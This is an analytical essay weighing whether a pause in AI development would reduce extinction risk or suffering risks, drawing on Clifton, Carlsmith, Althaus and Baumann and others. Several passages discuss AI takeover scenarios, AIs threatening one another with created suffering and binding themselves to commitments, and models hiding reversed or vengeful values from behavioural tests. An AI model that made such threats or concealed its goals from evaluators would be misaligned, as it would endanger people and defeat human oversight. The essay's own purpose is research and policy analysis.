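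Someone focused on preventing extinction could call most of these futures successes with a serious flaw, because humanity has survived, most lives are good, and people may yet correct the flaw. To someone who puts suffering first, the number of victims matters more. One star might support 10^25 minds. If one in a billion of them is in agony, there are 10^16 victims, more than a million times the number of people alive today. Some people with this view would prefer an empty galaxy to such a future, although they would much rather have the good future without the victims.

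One reason for optimism is that people cause most suffering because it is convenient. Sotala and Gloor cite an argument that people are "not evil, just lazy", so factory farming would end if meat grown from cells became cheaper. They find this only partly reassuring, because the convenient option could also be a cruel one, such as a computer game full of characters who can feel pain.

Another reason is that people who survive can reflect on their values and change course. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that they may settle distant stars before they have reflected enough, and that civilisations so far apart would struggle to coordinate. This objection is weaker if a single power keeps control of all settlement, because that power could choose to delay it until people had reflected enough.

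### A cruel or fanatical ruler

A ruler who takes pleasure in suffering, or thinks it deserved, might keep humanity alive to make it suffer. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, call people malevolent if they are extremely manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed and reportedly watched the film repeatedly. Malevolent people may be overrepresented among leaders, since some of these traits go with an obsession with power and may help in getting it.

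Past dictators eventually died, and they depended on soldiers and officials who might turn against them. A dictator with obedient AI would need far fewer people. If he could also copy his mind into a computer, he might never die. Althaus and Baumann say that permanent rule by such a person would be both an existential risk and a significant s-risk, because nobody would be left to restrain him.

This outcome is bad on both views, but for different reasons. On an extinction-focused view, it is a permanent loss comparable to extinction, since humanity never gets the future it could have had. Someone might even prefer it to extinction, because living people have at least some chance of escaping. On a suffering-focused view, it may be far worse than extinction. An indifferent AI creates suffering only where suffering is useful, whereas a sadistic ruler could use the resources of whole planets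 to create it for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor point out that advanced technology could heal victims and keep them alive indefinitely, so death would no longer limit how long torture could last.

A ruler can inflict cruelty without enjoying it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. By its count, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus worries that fanatics may think it morally good to make wrongdoers suffer terribly, and they may count everyone who rejects their ideology as a wrongdoer. The wish to see wrongdoers suffer is also common among non-fanatics, so it could easily survive into the far future.

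From this standpoint, a ruler who only wants power is less frightening than a fanatic. In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one contributor argues that such a ruler has no reason to inflict endless suffering and would be open to compromise. Someone focused on extinction has less reason to care about the difference, since either ruler could deprive humanity of its future.

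The historical evidence is weak. Althaus and Baumann concede that political instability or extremist ideology may explain the great atrocities better than leaders' personalities. Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. And nobody can infer from a handful of twentieth-century dictators how likely a permanent one is. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. People who still prioritize them do so because they multiply the small probability by an enormous amount of suffering.

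#### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) thinks a takeover by a person could plausibly be worse than one by AI. He expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person does, and notes that current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people. Forethought, which published the note, adds the caveat that future systems will get much more training in economically useful tasks and a smaller share of training in being helpful and honest, which could make them less nice.

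A larger difficulty is that an AI that seizes power probably has worse values than the average AI, and a person who does so probably has worse values than the average person. According to the discussion of *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, AI values are also much harder to predict than human ones. So even if the average AI is kinder than the average person, an AI that seizes power could still be worse than a person who does.

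Most of the strange goals an AI could have involve neither causing nor preventing suffering, so an AI with very alien values would probably be mainly an extinction risk. Human values vary less, but their worst forms include sadism and revenge. Someone concerned mainly with extinction therefore has more reason to fear the AI, while someone concerned mainly with suffering has more reason to fear the human.

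### Several rivals and the loss of humanity's future

If several powers remain after takeoff, they may go to war. Powerful AI could give each of them new weapons, and a war between them might kill everybody or leave too few survivors to rebuild. For extinction-focused people, this is the most obvious objection to a multipolar outcome. Suffering-focused people share it to the extent that the war itself causes suffering.

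Competition can also make developers careless. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that developers in a race have most reason to skip safety measures that prevent rare disasters without making an AI better at ordinary work. A multipolar world can then become unipolar by accident, if one competitor loses control of an AI that defeats all the others. The dominant power would then be an indifferent AI, as in the first case.

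People might also lose control without a war or accident. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, discusses how in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover with David Duvenaud*. Governments and companies now depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. Once AI does this work better, people have less to bargain with, and even their property rights may erode. A country that kept people in charge out of principle might fall behind one that did not.

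Duvenaud compares this to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned all the land and had all the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The aristocrats remained comfortable, though, and most had nothing to fear from factory owners, so the comparison is better evidence that people could lose power than that they would die. Someone focused on extinction may still see a permanent loss of power as comparable to extinction, because people would no longer decide what happens to the world.

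A suffering-focused person worries about what the same competition would do to the AIs, or the copied human minds, that do the work. Bostrom points out that nobody can be sure happy minds are the most productive. If anxious or unhappy ones did more work, an employer who insisted on happy workers might go out of business, even if every employer would prefer a world of happy workers. Sotala and Gloor mention a more optimistic forecast by the economist Robin Hanson, in which copied minds work most of the time but are generally content. They reply that this depends on productivity and well-being happening to coincide. A single power could forbid designing minds to be unhappy, whereas rivals would have to agree to forbid it and check that everyone complied.

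### Threats between powerful AIs

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) starts from the presumption that one dominant actor poses less risk of conflict than several, at least once it is dominant. An AI with no rivals has nobody to fight or blackmail. Clifton is especially concerned with conflicts in which powerful AIs threaten one another, which many suffering-focused writers regard as a possible source of the worst outcomes.

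#### How a threat to cause suffering can pay

Suppose there are two powerful AIs. One, the guardian, acts for people who care about suffering, while its rival only wants more data centres. The rival threatens to create a billion minds in agony unless the guardian hands over some data centres. The rival gains nothing from the agony, but it can use the guardian's concern as leverage. The threat would not work on a guardian that didn't care about suffering.

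Clifton uses a simple game with illustrative payoffs to study such cases.

| | Rival threatens | Rival does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian gives in | Guardian −5, rival +5 | Both 0 |
| Guardian refuses | Guardian −10, rival −2 | Both 0 |

If the guardian refuses, the rival carries out the threat and loses 2. Let p be the chance that the guardian gives in. The threat is worth 5p − 2(1 − p), or 7p − 2, to the rival, which is positive whenever p is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. A rational rival could therefore make a threat even when it expects that it will probably have to carry it out.

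The calculation assumes that the rival would carry out its threat. But once the guardian has refused, creating the suffering would take some effort and gain the rival nothing, so a clever guardian might refuse and expect the rival to back down. The rival can avoid this by committing itself in advance. For example, it might rewrite its own code so that punishment automatically follows a refusal, and let the guardian inspect the code. People can rarely bind themselves so firmly or prove so clearly that they have done it.

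A threat can also be believable for other reasons. An AI that expects many such disputes may carry out one threat to make the next more effective. Training could also leave AIs with something like a human sense of grievance. In experiments, people often reject an unfair share of a sum of money even though both sides then get nothing. An AI that had learned this habit might punish a refusal even if this left it worse off.

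#### Why both sides may commit at once

The guardian can protect itself in the same way, by visibly binding itself never to give in, which makes threatening it pointless. Each side therefore does best if it commits first and the other sees this in time. Clifton compares this to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each tries to make the other swerve. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both drivers do so at about the same time, they crash.

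In his version of Chicken, both players get 0 if neither commits. If only one commits, that player gets 1 and the other loses 1. If both commit, each loses 10. The game has an equilibrium in which each player commits with a probability of 10 per cent, because at that rate committing and holding back have the same expected payoff. Both players then commit in 1 per cent of encounters. Over 100 independent encounters, the chance of this happening at least once is about 63 per cent.

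Transparency could help, because AIs that can watch each other closely can notice a dangerous commitment before it is complete. But a commitment is useful only if the other side can see it, so transparency also gives each AI more reason to make one.

#### Why they may fail to strike a deal

Fighting is wasteful, so both sides should usually prefer some agreement to a fight. Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. If both know that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it expects 60 − 20 = 40 from a fight, and the second expects 40 − 20 = 20. Any split that gives the first between 40 and 80 is better for both. Even if the resources can't be split, the AIs could draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance for the first, and avoid the losses from fighting.

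Clifton, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, considers two reasons rational opponents might fight anyway. One is private information. If each AI has secret capabilities and believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each expects 60 from a fight, so neither will settle for less. Together they want 120, but there is only 100 to share. They could compare their strength honestly, but each would do better by exaggerating, and revealing a secret weapon might make it useless.

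Agreement is easier when fighting would do more damage. If the damage to each AI were 40 instead of 20, each would expect a net 40 from fighting, and both would accept an equal split. But only damage that the AIs care about has this effect. If a war filled computers with suffering minds that neither AI valued, their suffering would not discourage the war.

The other explanation is that promises may not be believable. If one AI is growing stronger quickly, it can offer a fair division today but may demand more next month. Its opponent may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. A fast takeoff makes this problem worse because the balance of power could shift within weeks.

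Even AIs that want a fair deal may disagree about what is fair. One might insist on an equal split and another on a split in proportion to compute. Clifton describes a safer kind of commitment, in which each AI carries out its threat only if the other rejects a particular reasonable division. This works if both have the same division in mind, but otherwise both may carry out their threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk fears that developers who train their AIs separately could give them incompatible standards of fairness.

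#### Threats that do less harm

One proposed safeguard is to give the guardian a surrogate goal of preventing something harmless, such as anyone writing down a certain meaningless number. Its designers would make it respond to threats to write the number as it would to threats to cause suffering. If threatening to write the number is slightly easier, the rival will do that instead. The guardian may still have to give up data centres, but if bargaining fails, the rival will write down the number rather than cause suffering.

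The rival has to believe that the new goal is real, and the change must not attract many more threats. Clifton acknowledges that research on commitment could also backfire by teaching AIs or their owners to make better threats. All of these arguments assume that AIs will reason roughly as game theory describes, which nobody can yet confirm.

The view concerned only with humanity's future and the view concerned with suffering disagree most about conflict between AIs. If two AIs fight over distant stars after people have died out, humanity has nothing more to lose, but the worst suffering may still be to come.

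### Can rivals keep one another in check?

Althaus and Baumann's argument about dictators suggests a case for having several powers. If a malevolent ruler is dangerous because nobody can stop him, rivals who can resist him are a safeguard. This appeals to people with either view, since strong opponents prevent a tyrant from closing off humanity's future or hurting whomever he likes.

Rivals also have to compromise, which can protect victims whom most people ignore. Suppose one power with 5 per cent of the world's resources cares about digital minds, and the others don't. Building workers that cannot suffer would reduce the others' output by 1 per cent. The small power could offer them something worth more than that in return, and both sides would gain. An indifferent ruler with no rivals would have no reason to accept such an offer, because it could take whatever the small power had. The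 Center on Long-Term Risk expects that in a political system with more compromise, even a minority who cared about weaker beings could prevent a large share of the suffering that others cause by neglect.

Sotala and Gloor report a related argument by Carl Shulman. Some civilisations might spend part of their resources on producing as much happiness as possible, and others might produce suffering just as efficiently. If even a slight preference for happiness prevails, happiness could outweigh suffering overall, unless a single uncaring power prevents anyone from creating it. This may comfort classical utilitarians, but not the many suffering-focused people who deny that happiness in one place makes up for agony in another.

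Compromise works best when the parties want different things and can check that everyone keeps the bargain. It works badly with sadists and fanatics, who may want exactly what the others most want to prevent. It also becomes harder to enforce once the parties have settled distant stars. A small power's concern about suffering makes it a useful negotiator, but also makes it the easiest to blackmail by threatening to cause suffering.

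Clifton doesn't claim to know which distribution of power is safest, and notes that scholars of international relations have long studied the question without finding a simple answer. A suffering-focused person who could choose the ruler would probably choose one compassionate power. If the ruler's character were unknown, several powers that could bargain would look better, because one cruel person would be less likely to decide everything. But those powers might also make threats. An extinction-focused person faces a similar choice, but has less reason to fear threats to create suffering and more reason to fear any race that leads to an uncontrolled AI.

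### Near misses

An AI can also fail by getting human values almost right, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a near miss. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems has no particular reason to pursue happiness or pain. But an AI trained to care about them has to represent both, and a small error could make it pursue the wrong one.

OpenAI once made a harmless error of this kind. While its researchers were training a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, a bug made the model produce as many of them as it could. A similar mistake could cause a superintelligent AI built to reduce suffering to increase it instead.

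Subtler errors are possible too. An AI might try to create as many happy minds as possible but have a false idea of happiness, and so fill the universe with miserable ones. It might also learn its values from history and give too much weight to the wrong parts. Sotala and Gloor give the example of Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought the risk of improper dreams mattered more than the pain. An AI with a slight bias towards such values could permit a great deal of suffering in a world that otherwise looked much like a utopia.

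On an extinction-focused view, a near miss, meaning an AI with almost the right values, can be less bad than an indifferent AI because people and some of what they value may survive. On a suffering-focused view, a near miss can be much worse, since an AI that cares about minds is likely to create many of them and control how they feel.

#### Does better understanding help?

Understanding models better could make near misses more likely before it makes them less likely. The invented figures below show how this could happen as people get better at giving an AI human values.

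| Ability to give an AI human values | Indifferent AI | Near miss | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Good | 10% | 3% | 87% |

With poor methods, nearly all failures are far from the target. Moderate methods produce many more successes but also five times as many near misses. Someone who cares only about extinction would prefer each row of the table to the one above it. Someone who thinks a near miss is 100 times as bad as an indifferent AI would rank the middle row worst, and might be unsure whether the bottom row is better than the top one. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so the table cannot show where today's methods stand.

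The risk also depends on which kind of understanding the pause produces. Learning how to put values into an AI makes near misses possible, but learning how to read the values it already has lets developers find the error before they give the AI any power. Interpretability research is mainly about reading, so there is reason to hope that a pause spent on it would lower the risk. For example, if researchers could see which states an AI treats as happiness, they might notice that some of them are really suffering.

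Behavioural tests alone are less reassuring. A reversed goal would probably be obvious from the AI's behaviour, as it was with OpenAI's model, unless the AI hid it. But an AI whose idea of happiness is wrong only for kinds of mind that don't exist yet could pass every test developers can stage. A weak understanding condition might then let through the AI that suffering-focused people fear most.

Methods for controlling an AI's values also help whoever is in charge of it. A cruel ruler could use them to build an AI that obeys him. Because of this, near misses, and doubts about how humans would treat digital minds, the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks alignment work is unlikely to reliably reduce s-risks. It does not claim that such work increases them, and alignment does make s-risks from an uncontrolled AI less likely.

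Designers could try to stay further from the dangerous errors by not giving an AI a complete description of what people value, a proposal by Yudkowsky that Sotala and Gloor discuss. If the AI has no information about which futures are worse than death, reversing its goal won't lead it to one. Such a limited AI could not build a utopia by itself, but it might do a particular job safely while people worked out what to do next.

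They also suggest fallback goals, simpler aims that take over if an AI's main values fail certain safety checks. Reducing suffering might be a good fallback goal for an AI with no rivals, but if it had rivals, they could create suffering to blackmail it.

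## Whether each moral view should favour the pause

Two people can agree about all the possible effects of a pause and still disagree about whether to have one, because they count different harms. Each has to weigh what an orderly release would achieve against the damage a breakdown would do, and estimate which outcome is more likely.

Let q be the chance that the pause ends in an orderly release and not in a breakdown. Let G be the gain from an orderly release, meaning how far it lowers the risk that a given view cares about, compared with never pausing. Let L be the loss from a breakdown, meaning how far it raises that risk. The view favours the pause when

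q × G > (1 − q) × L

or, rearranged, when q is greater than L/(G + L).

### How likely an orderly release has to be

The numbers in these examples are invented. Suppose researchers use the pause to learn how to keep AI under control, and an orderly release lowers the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points. If the pause breaks down instead, it starts a race that raises the risk by 5 points. Someone focused on preventing extinction should favour the pause if q, the probability of an orderly release, is above 5/15, or one third.

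The same events could look worse to someone focused on suffering. Better control over AI does little for digital minds if the people in control don't care about them, so an orderly release might lower s-risk by only 0.5 points. A breakdown might raise it by 1.5 points, because it leaves several powerful AIs threatening one another. This person should favour the pause only if q is above 1.5/2, or 75 per cent. If q is 50 per cent, the pause on average lowers extinction risk by 2.5 points and raises s-risk by 0.5 points.

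Other numbers reverse the order. Suppose researchers spend the pause learning to read what AIs value, and catch the cruel ones and the near misses. An orderly release might then lower s-risk by 1.5 points and extinction risk by 4. If the pause breaks down, a secret project might lose control of an indifferent AI, which would kill everyone but create few minds that can suffer. Suppose a breakdown therefore raises extinction risk by 8 points and s-risk by 0.5.

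| | Orderly release lowers risk by | Breakdown raises risk by | q must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, extinction | 10 points | 5 points | 33% |
| First example, s-risk | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 75% |
| Second example, extinction | 4 points | 8 points | 67% |
| Second example, s-risk | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 25% |

The threshold depends on the ratio of loss to gain, not on their size. Someone who thinks an s-risk is a million times worse than extinction still gets a threshold of 75 per cent in the first example if they count only s-risk. Most people count both harms. If one point of s-risk seems as bad to them as ten points of extinction risk, the gain in the first example is 10 + 5 = 15, the loss is 5 + 15 = 20, and q has to be above 57 per cent.

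A longer pause is more likely to break down. If a pause has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down each year, q is 81 per cent for a two-year pause, 73 per cent for three years and 35 per cent for ten. With the thresholds from the first example, the suffering-focused person could support a pause of at most two years, and the extinction-focused person one of at most ten. These limits assume that the gain and loss are the same for every length of pause. But researchers learn less in a short pause, and a breakdown after ten years of growing compute is much more dangerous than one after two.

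### What affects the chance of an orderly release

People often describe an AI race between two countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. If that were right, q would be low for any pause that relied on goodwill. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other does too.

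In his example, a country faces a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. The country therefore has good reason to rush if its rival is rushing. If the rival waits, rushing would raise the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, so the country may well prefer to wait too.

Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as a few more invented numbers illustrate. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a future led by the country itself 1, a future led by its rival 0.5, and a shared future 0.75, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Waiting is then worth 0.675 if the rival waits and 0.2 if the rival rushes, while rushing is worth 0.5 and 0.35 respectively. The country should wait if it thinks its rival is more than about 46 per cent likely to wait. A government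 can therefore cause a pause to break down by repeatedly announcing that the other side will cheat.

The result also depends on how much the two sides dislike each other. If the country thought a future led by its rival was no better than extinction, and valued a shared one at 0.5, it would do better to rush no matter what its rival did. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway.

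Improving algorithms also lower q over time. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous AI for a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer, but he doubts it could do so for decades. He thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for safety research anyway.

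An international pause may also be hard to end in an orderly way. Before assessors can approve the next model, they have to see how the developer built it. A national regulator can usually keep a developer's methods secret from competing companies. But the staff of an international body might pass American methods to China, or Chinese methods to the United States, and any secret project in the receiving country would benefit immediately. Carlsmith sees this as a significant obstacle to cooperation between rivals, and is more optimistic about regulation within one country.

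The starting date also matters. *The Closing Window* (2026) analyses which world events and changes in AI development would make it harder for governments to restrain AI later. If governments are losing their ability to restrain AI, a pause that starts in 2030 has a lower q than one that starts now. But Carlsmith expects that political support could grow a great deal once AI visibly transforms people's lives, and a pause with strong support is less likely to collapse.

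### What extinction-focused writers conclude

*The standard case for delaying AI* outlines the usual argument that delay gives governments time to regulate and researchers time to work on alignment, which lowers the chance that humanity dies out or loses control of its future. People alive today would wait longer for medical breakthroughs, and some would die in the meantime, but supporters consider this harm negligible compared with the loss of all future generations.

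People can agree that AI could destroy the world and still disagree about whether a pause would help. Everyone in the 2023 debate described in *Pause For Thought* thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause would make things better or worse.

Carlsmith supports serious efforts to make restraint possible. He starts with an ideal world in which governments can start and stop a pause at will. Even there, people die during the wait, as in Bostrom's calculation, and humanity remains exposed to engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which a safe superintelligence might help prevent. He puts an average person's risk of death at about 0.75 per cent a year, and thinks the 2.5 per cent Bostrom assumes is too high. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent a year. Another year of waiting is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the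 risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks waiting could easily achieve such reductions for years, though maybe not for decades.

The break-even rule should also include this extra risk, since it is incurred however the pause ends. At 0.1 points a year, a ten-year pause adds one point of existential risk. In the first example, the extinction-focused person would then need q to be above (5 + 1)/15, or 40 per cent instead of 33.

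In the real world, Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power, especially if one country enforced it through military dominance, or that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. He also lists the risk that an overhang could harm a society that hasn't adapted to the accumulated progress. He thinks that, as more evidence comes in, these downsides could outweigh the benefits of a particular pause even while AI remains dangerous. He therefore prefers checks at each new level of capability to one long pause, and criticises advocates who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before scaling resumes.

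But he thinks many opponents avoid a basic problem. If they admit that in some realistic cases humanity survives only by slowing down, then by refusing ever to slow down they accept that humanity will die in those cases.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a much longer halt. According to Carlsmith, they argue in their 2025 book that a threat to everyone alive would justify an effort on the scale of the Second World War, for which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. They don't expect today's researchers to solve alignment even with more time. They would use the pause to enhance human intelligence, and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, which is longer than he thinks a pause is likely to last. He also doesn't think people should give up on alignment research in the meantime.

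As with the dry tinder argument, the default risk matters, and people who expect disaster without a pause can accept poor odds. Greg Colbourn, a donor to and advocate for the campaign group PauseAI, is one example. He took part in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks misaligned superintelligence is about 90 per cent likely to wipe out life on Earth this century unless governments enforce a global moratorium. If he is right, a breakdown can add at most 10 percentage points to the risk. If an orderly release would lower the risk by 40 points, q has to be above only 10/50, or 20 per cent. On Belrose's estimate of at most 2 per cent, an orderly release could lower the risk by at most 2 points, so if a breakdown would add 5 points, q has to be above 71 per cent.

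In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky's view of an American moratorium also depends mainly on q, because he cares whether the moratorium has enough public support to last. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company, and Carlsmith works there. Both have a personal reason to be lenient towards AI companies, which makes their support for restraint somewhat more persuasive.

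### What suffering-focused writers conclude

Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, calls it "highly uncertain" whether any realistic pause would be beneficial overall. He thinks this holds for almost every impartial set of values, not only his own, and that most advocates of a pause are too confident. He isn't opposed to campaigning for one, and says a reasonable person could conclude that it helps.

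His other reservation is about how to spend limited time and money. Even if a pause passed the break-even test, someone might do more good by working on something else. Vinding thinks it is more promising to design AI so that its worst failures are less terrible, and to persuade more people to take s-risks seriously. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* describes a more general version of this dispute. Supporters of focusing on AI argue that AI could soon transform the world, while sceptics fear that people will neglect more reliable ways of reducing suffering.

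#### Whether human control is better

Vinding objects to treating human control of AI as good and loss of control as bad. He cites Brian Tomasik, another writer on suffering, who sees only a 52 per cent chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. In the symposium that Tremlett organised, the philosopher Will MacAskill likewise separated making human-controlled futures more likely from making them better. A pause to understand models mainly makes human-controlled futures more likely.

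Tomasik's estimate greatly changes the break-even rule. Suppose an orderly release affects s-risk only by making human control more likely, and that this would either lower or raise s-risk by 0.5 points. With a 52 per cent chance of the better result, the average reduction is 0.02 points. If a breakdown still adds 1.5 points, q has to be almost 99 per cent to break even. The calculation assumes that the good and bad effects are equally large, which Tomasik's figure does not imply. It also leaves out anything researchers learn about cruelty or threats, so it could easily be wrong for a pause devoted to those subjects.

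Vinding concludes that preventing horrific futures under human control is about as urgent as preventing them under AI control. A supporter of a moratorium replied on the forum that Vinding gives no argument for this, and that superintelligence could cause suffering on a far larger scale because it is so much more powerful than people. But people in control of a superintelligence would have the same power, so the disagreement should be about whether people or the AI would be more likely to use it in ways that cause suffering.

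#### Whether a pause makes conflict more likely

In the same forum discussion, the supporter argued that a moratorium lasting at least a decade would lower s-risks as well as extinction risk, and leave time to stop people from taking factory farming into space. The critic replied that a pause might give more groups time to build advanced AI, which would make a multipolar outcome more likely and increase the risk of conflicts between AIs that cause enormous suffering.

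The supporter answered that this would not be a proper pause. A real moratorium would create a global taboo, so that as few people worked on advanced AI as now work on eugenics. The critic pointed out that other groups could still study existing research and build power plants and data centres, so they would be ready to train leading models when the moratorium ended. The supporter said it wouldn't end until the world agreed to accept the remaining risk. The critic then asked what would stop one country from leaving and others from following, and why anyone should trust the world's judgement about s-risks. The supporter thought the superpowers could enforce the rules on everyone else, and conceded that their judgement wouldn't be trustworthy, but thought this far better than the present situation.

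Much of this disagreement is about q. The supporter defines a proper moratorium as one that holds until everybody agrees to end it. This assumes that q is close to 100 per cent, which makes almost any pause look good. The critic is asking about the pause that governments would actually manage. A taboo on research would slow the followers' progress in algorithms, but it wouldn't stop them from building data centres for other purposes. The reply therefore doesn't resolve the critic's worry unless the moratorium also limits chips.

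However, more competitors do not always mean more s-risk, since several powers that can bargain may be better than one cruel or indifferent power. An orderly pause could give them time to set up ways to bargain, but a pause that broke down would not.

### When nobody can tell whether a pause helps

Some people doubt that anyone can estimate the gain or the loss well enough to use the rule. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses this as the problem of cluelessness. The chance of an s-risk in the far future may depend on details that people today can't foresee, and a small improvement now could fade or become harmful.

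Cluelessness is different from thinking that the odds are even. Suppose a suffering-focused person knows only that an orderly release would lower s-risk by between 0.1 and 2 points, and that a breakdown would raise it by between 0.2 and 3. The q needed to justify a pause could then be anywhere from 9 to 97 per cent, so a better estimate of q would rarely settle whether to pause. If an orderly release might itself raise s-risk, even certainty about q wouldn't help.

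One response is to focus on states of the world that would last a very long time once they began, such as permanent rule by one AI. If some of these are much more likely than others to lead to s-risks, people need to predict events only until the world enters one. For a pause, that means judging who will hold power after takeoff and what they will want, which is easier than predicting the next million years but still hard. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that people may not be able to tell which lasting states are dangerous.

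Another response is to leave later generations better placed to prevent s-risks, since they will know more about what causes them. A pause that preserves human control might do this, but it might also preserve control for people who feel no concern for digital minds. It would therefore help more reliably if it came with stronger norms against actions that risk immense suffering.

Extinction-focused people face the same problem, because Carlsmith's worries about tyranny and lost leads could also change whether a pause looks good or bad on their view. But they can point to a fairly direct connection between more safety research and a lower risk of losing control. Suffering-focused people have less reason to be confident in either direction, because it is uncertain whether human control would reduce suffering.

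### Terms both views could accept

Suffering-focused people could ask for changes to a proposed pause that increase what they gain from it or reduce what they lose, without making extinction more likely.

The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that training could select for a wish to harm others, much as evolution seems to have done in people, or that AI could learn vengeful behaviour by imitating human writing. It cites Bing's chatbot as an example. The understanding condition could require developers to show that their models have no such tendencies before scaling resumes. In one possible test, another agent cheats the model in a simulated negotiation, and the model can then hurt the cheat, but only by making itself worse off and with nothing to gain later. A model that repeatedly does so would fail. Since a model might recognise the test, assessors would also want to examine its internal workings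 when it has the chance to take revenge.

People focused on extinction have their own reason to want this test, because a vengeful AI might turn on its developers or start a war. The test would need careful design, since an AI that never punished cheating would be easy to exploit, and the threat of moderate punishment can help both sides keep an agreement. Assessors should look for harm that serves no such purpose or far exceeds what the purpose requires.

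The condition could also cover how models treat other AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers research on cooperation between AI systems neglected, and arguably a more robust way to reduce s-risks than general alignment work. Developers might have to predict when their models would make threats, carry them out, or reject a fair compromise. Some of this knowledge would remain useful if the pause collapsed, so it could reduce the loss as well as raise the gain.

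None of these tests would catch a cruel person who controls an obedient AI. The rules of the pause matter more for guarding against such a person. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and adding sunset clauses so that emergency powers expire. Both views have reason to support these measures, since both regard permanent tyranny as a disaster.

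In the first example, suppose such terms doubled the fall in s-risk after an orderly release, from 0.5 points to 1, and cut the rise after a breakdown from 1.5 points to 0.5. The suffering-focused threshold would drop from 75 per cent to 33 per cent, the same as the extinction-focused threshold.

#### Why compromise can be worthwhile

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which people who fear s-risks lobby against space exploration while others lobby for it. If their efforts cancel out, both sides have wasted money they could have spent on a version of space exploration acceptable to each. Campaigns for and against a pause could waste money in the same way.

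Suppose q is 60 per cent. In the first example, the original pause lowers extinction risk by 4 points on average and raises s-risk by 0.3. If the extra tests take effort away from other safety research, the fall in extinction risk after an orderly release might shrink from 10 points to 9. The revised pause then lowers extinction risk by 3.4 points on average and s-risk by 0.4, so both groups prefer it to no pause.

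Extinction-focused people give up 0.6 points in this bargain, but they still gain if the wider support raises the chance that governments adopt the pause from, say, 20 to 24 per cent. Suffering-focused people are a small group, and their support alone might not have that much influence. But extinction-focused people may also be unsure of their own moral view, and the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that people disagree much more about what makes a future good than about whether extreme suffering is bad. Extinction-focused people might therefore accept some of these terms even if offered nothing in return.
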